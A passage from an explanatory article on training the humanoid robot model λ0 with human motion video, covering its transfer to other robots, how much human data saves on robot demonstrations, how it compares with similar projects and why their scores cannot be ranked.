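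But the experiment also suggests that human data can't fully replace robot data, because the model needed a lot of varied robot data before it could learn anything useful from people. Human data were nearly as good as data from the target robot for the eggs and the dresser, but in a separate comparison on clearing the table, the model scored 25% with human data alone and 65% with data from the target robot. Human data and data from a different type of robot both helped on this task, but neither matched data from the target robot.

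#### Why did λ0 benefit from human data so early?

λ0 seems to contradict this finding. Its starting point, Qwen3.5-2B, is a general model for pictures and text, much like the version of Physical Intelligence's model that gained nothing from human data. Yet human data raised λ0's success from 15% to 62.5%.

The most likely explanation is Alibaba's conversion, which meant λ0 did not have to learn how a human hand position relates to a command for the G1. Alibaba also had about 35 times as many hours of recordings for the second stage alone, and trained on them before the robot data instead of mixing the two.

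If this is right, developers can either collect a lot of varied robot data, so that human video needs little preparation, or put more work into converting the video. λ0 masks parts of the image and uses a humanoid robot because it moves like a person. Physical Intelligence, which prefers the first option, argues in its blog post that methods such as these tend to gain transferability at the expense of generality.

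But varied robot training may not be enough for a robot as unusual as the G1. When Chen and colleagues taught the G1 to close a laptop, they started from π0.5's weights, but the model still scored zero until they corrected the hand positions. They used no robot data from the G1, whereas Kareer and colleagues had plenty from their target robots. A useful test would be to train π0.5 on HumanVerse with and without Alibaba's conversion, then give both versions the same G1 demonstrations.

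### Would it work on another robot?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested λ0 only on the G1, "leaving transfer to full-sized humanoids untested". They also call the alignment between people and robots imperfect, because the two still differ in proportions, viewpoint and the movements they can make. The October paper's conclusion doesn't repeat this warning.

A full-sized humanoid is closer to a person in height, so the software wouldn't have to stretch the robot's reach as much to put the hand on a cup. But much of the error in hand position came from the controller, SONIC, rather than the difference in size. A larger robot would need its own version of SONIC, which would make its own errors. It would also be heavier, so its arms would probably be harder to stop precisely and a fall would do more damage.

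Because the motion tokens work only with SONIC and the G1, Alibaba would also have to repeat the conversion and the second training stage. That would take a lot of computing but no new recordings.

The video would be harder than the movements to adapt for a taller robot. Alibaba's recordings match the G1's eye level, and a robot 1.7 metres tall would see the same table from about 40 centimetres higher. Software can recalculate a movement for a taller body, but it can't easily show the inside of a deep box that the camera never filmed. Recordings from a head-mounted camera, such as those in EgoDex, might suit a full-sized robot better.

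Some of what λ0 has learned should still carry over to other robots. Recognizing a chair and walking up to it before pushing it are useful skills for a robot of any height. The developers could test this by taking λ0's weights after the second stage, adding new input and output layers for a different humanoid, and training the model on a small number of that robot's demonstrations. If it did much better than a model that started from Qwen3.5-2B, this would show that λ0 had learned something from HumanVerse more general than how to control a G1.

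### How many robot demonstrations does human data save?

More human data kept improving λ0 up to the full 500 hours, and projects with much larger collections of hand data found that the benefits continued far beyond that. But this doesn't show how much robot data the recordings can replace, because Alibaba's developers varied only the human data and used the same robot demonstrations throughout. Their results do support the weaker conclusion that human data can replace some robot demonstrations, at least for someone satisfied with 15% success. Adding the human data raised λ0's success rate from 15% to 62.5%, so if that rate falls gradually as robot demonstrations are removed, λ0 could do without some of them and still reach 15%.

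A developer would care more about how many robot demonstrations it takes to reach 62.5% without human data. It could be twice R₀ or 50 times R₀, and the experiments don't narrow this down. The laptop and curtain tests compared human and robot data more directly, but they used human recordings of the same tasks, while most of HumanVerse covers other activities.

There may be no fixed rate at which human recordings can replace robot demonstrations. In the egg-sorting task, Physical Intelligence found that more varied robot training stopped helping after about 60% of the dataset if the model had no human recordings of sorting. With those recordings, the model kept improving as the robot training became more varied. Practice at putting eggs in cartons doesn't teach a robot to sort them by colour, but a robot that handles eggs better can make more use of the sorting rule once it has seen it. In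 cases like this, having more human data makes robot data more useful, and vice versa.

Even if human data do save robot demonstrations, they may not save labour overall. Recording HumanVerse took at least 500 person-hours. At the 141 person-seconds that a robot demonstration took in the laptop and curtain tests, the same labour would have produced

500 × 3,600 / 141 ≈ 12,800 robot demonstrations

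If HumanVerse saved 100 demonstrations per task, it would take 128 tasks to recover the labour. Alibaba has tested λ0 on four tasks with a real robot. The economic case for human data is much stronger if the same recordings can train several models or robots, or if other laboratories can use them. This is one reason the release of the full dataset and transfer to other robots matter so much.

### Other ways to use human data

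Five other humanoid projects use human data in different ways. The table is based mainly on the comparison in the *λ0* paper.

| Project | Human data | How the model uses them | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ0 | 500 hours of video with body and hand movement | Trains on them before the robot demonstrations | Amount of human data |
| Ψ0 | 829 hours of video with wrist and fingertip positions | Trains on them before learning the robot's joint movements | All of the video or a tenth of it |
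| EgoHumanoid | Video and body movement from the robot's own tasks | Trains on a mix of human and robot data | Number of human demonstrations and their share of the mix |
| OpenHLM | Movements recorded for the target tasks, without walking | Trains on a mix, after adapting to whole-body control | Number of whole-body robot demonstrations and types of data |
| WholeBodyVLA | 300 hours of video without recorded movements | Learns its own codes for movement, then links them to robot actions | Amount of video and number of robot demonstrations |
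| ω-0 | Public collections of video and whole-body movement | Learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move | Types of data and parts of the model |

**Staged training.** Ψ0 is the model most similar to λ0, but its human data cover only the hands. It did nearly as well as λ0 in SIMPLE but far worse on the real G1 robot in Alibaba's laboratory.

**Co-training.** EgoHumanoid and OpenHLM both mix robot data with human recordings chosen to suit the robot's tasks. EgoHumanoid's main result is a 51% improvement over robot data alone. This approach makes good use of a few recordings, but people have to make new ones for each group of tasks. OpenHLM focuses on the more practical question of which data and which type of robot command work best for a model that controls the whole body. Its recordings leave out walking, so the model has to learn from other data how to combine walking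 with handling objects.

WholeBodyVLA needs the least from its human data because it can learn from unlabelled video. In the usual version of this method, one network compresses the difference between two video frames into a short code, and another has to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. If the camera has moved towards a table, the code has to represent something like "forward". Robot demonstrations then teach the model which physical action produces that change.

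This approach works with ordinary first-person video, so nobody has to wear trackers. But a code may represent changes unrelated to the person's own movement, such as someone else walking past, and it can't directly represent legs that are out of frame. λ0 measures the movement instead, which is more precise but makes each hour of data more expensive.

**Predicting future scenes.** ω-0 learns to predict a compressed version of what the robot will see next. To predict how a table will look after a step forward, the model has to represent what the step does, which may help it choose a better one. Like λ0, it uses training data produced by running human movements through SONIC. The paper compares data sources but doesn't report how performance changes with the amount of human data, so it provides little evidence on whether adding more would keep improving performance.

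WholeBodyVLA's design is the most relevant to whether human data can replace robot demonstrations, because it varied the amounts of both. The resulting grid of scores can show how many robot demonstrations a given amount of human video saves. λ0's scaling experiment amounts to one row of such a grid. OpenHLM also varied the number of robot demonstrations, so it can show when adding more stops being worthwhile.

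### Why the scores can't be ranked

λ0's improvement from human data can look very different depending on how it is expressed, which makes it hard to compare with EgoHumanoid's 51%. The figures below all describe the effect of adding HumanVerse to λ0's training.

| Measure | Without HumanVerse | With HumanVerse | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 59.9% | 80.4% | 20.5 | 34% |
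| Success rate | 22.5% | 62.5% | 40.0 | 178% |

The same experiment can therefore show an improvement of anywhere from 20.5 to 178 "per cent". A low starting point also makes a relative gain look larger. A robot that goes from one success in 20 trials to three has tripled its success rate but still fails most of the time.

Laboratories also use different tasks, objects, hands and numbers of robot demonstrations. A robot pushing a cart a few metres will usually score higher than one picking up a bottle and opening a bin with its foot, even if the second has the better model. The *λ0* paper therefore compares these projects by their research questions and leaves out their scores.

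Running all the models in one laboratory removes some of these differences but introduces others. To adapt GR00T N1.6 to the G1, Alibaba's developers reset the action layers whose dimensions didn't match, which discarded part of what the model had learned. Their version of Ψ0 predicted 30 steps of movement at a time, while λ0 predicted 50. These choices are reasonable, but another team could choose differently and get different scores.

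Comparisons within a project are more reliable because the researchers can keep everything else the same. To find out which way of using human data works best, a laboratory could train three versions of one model, using the same robot and the same set of robot demonstrations. It could train one version on HumanVerse first, another on a mix, and a third on only the video. It could then repeat each with a quarter as many robot demonstrations.
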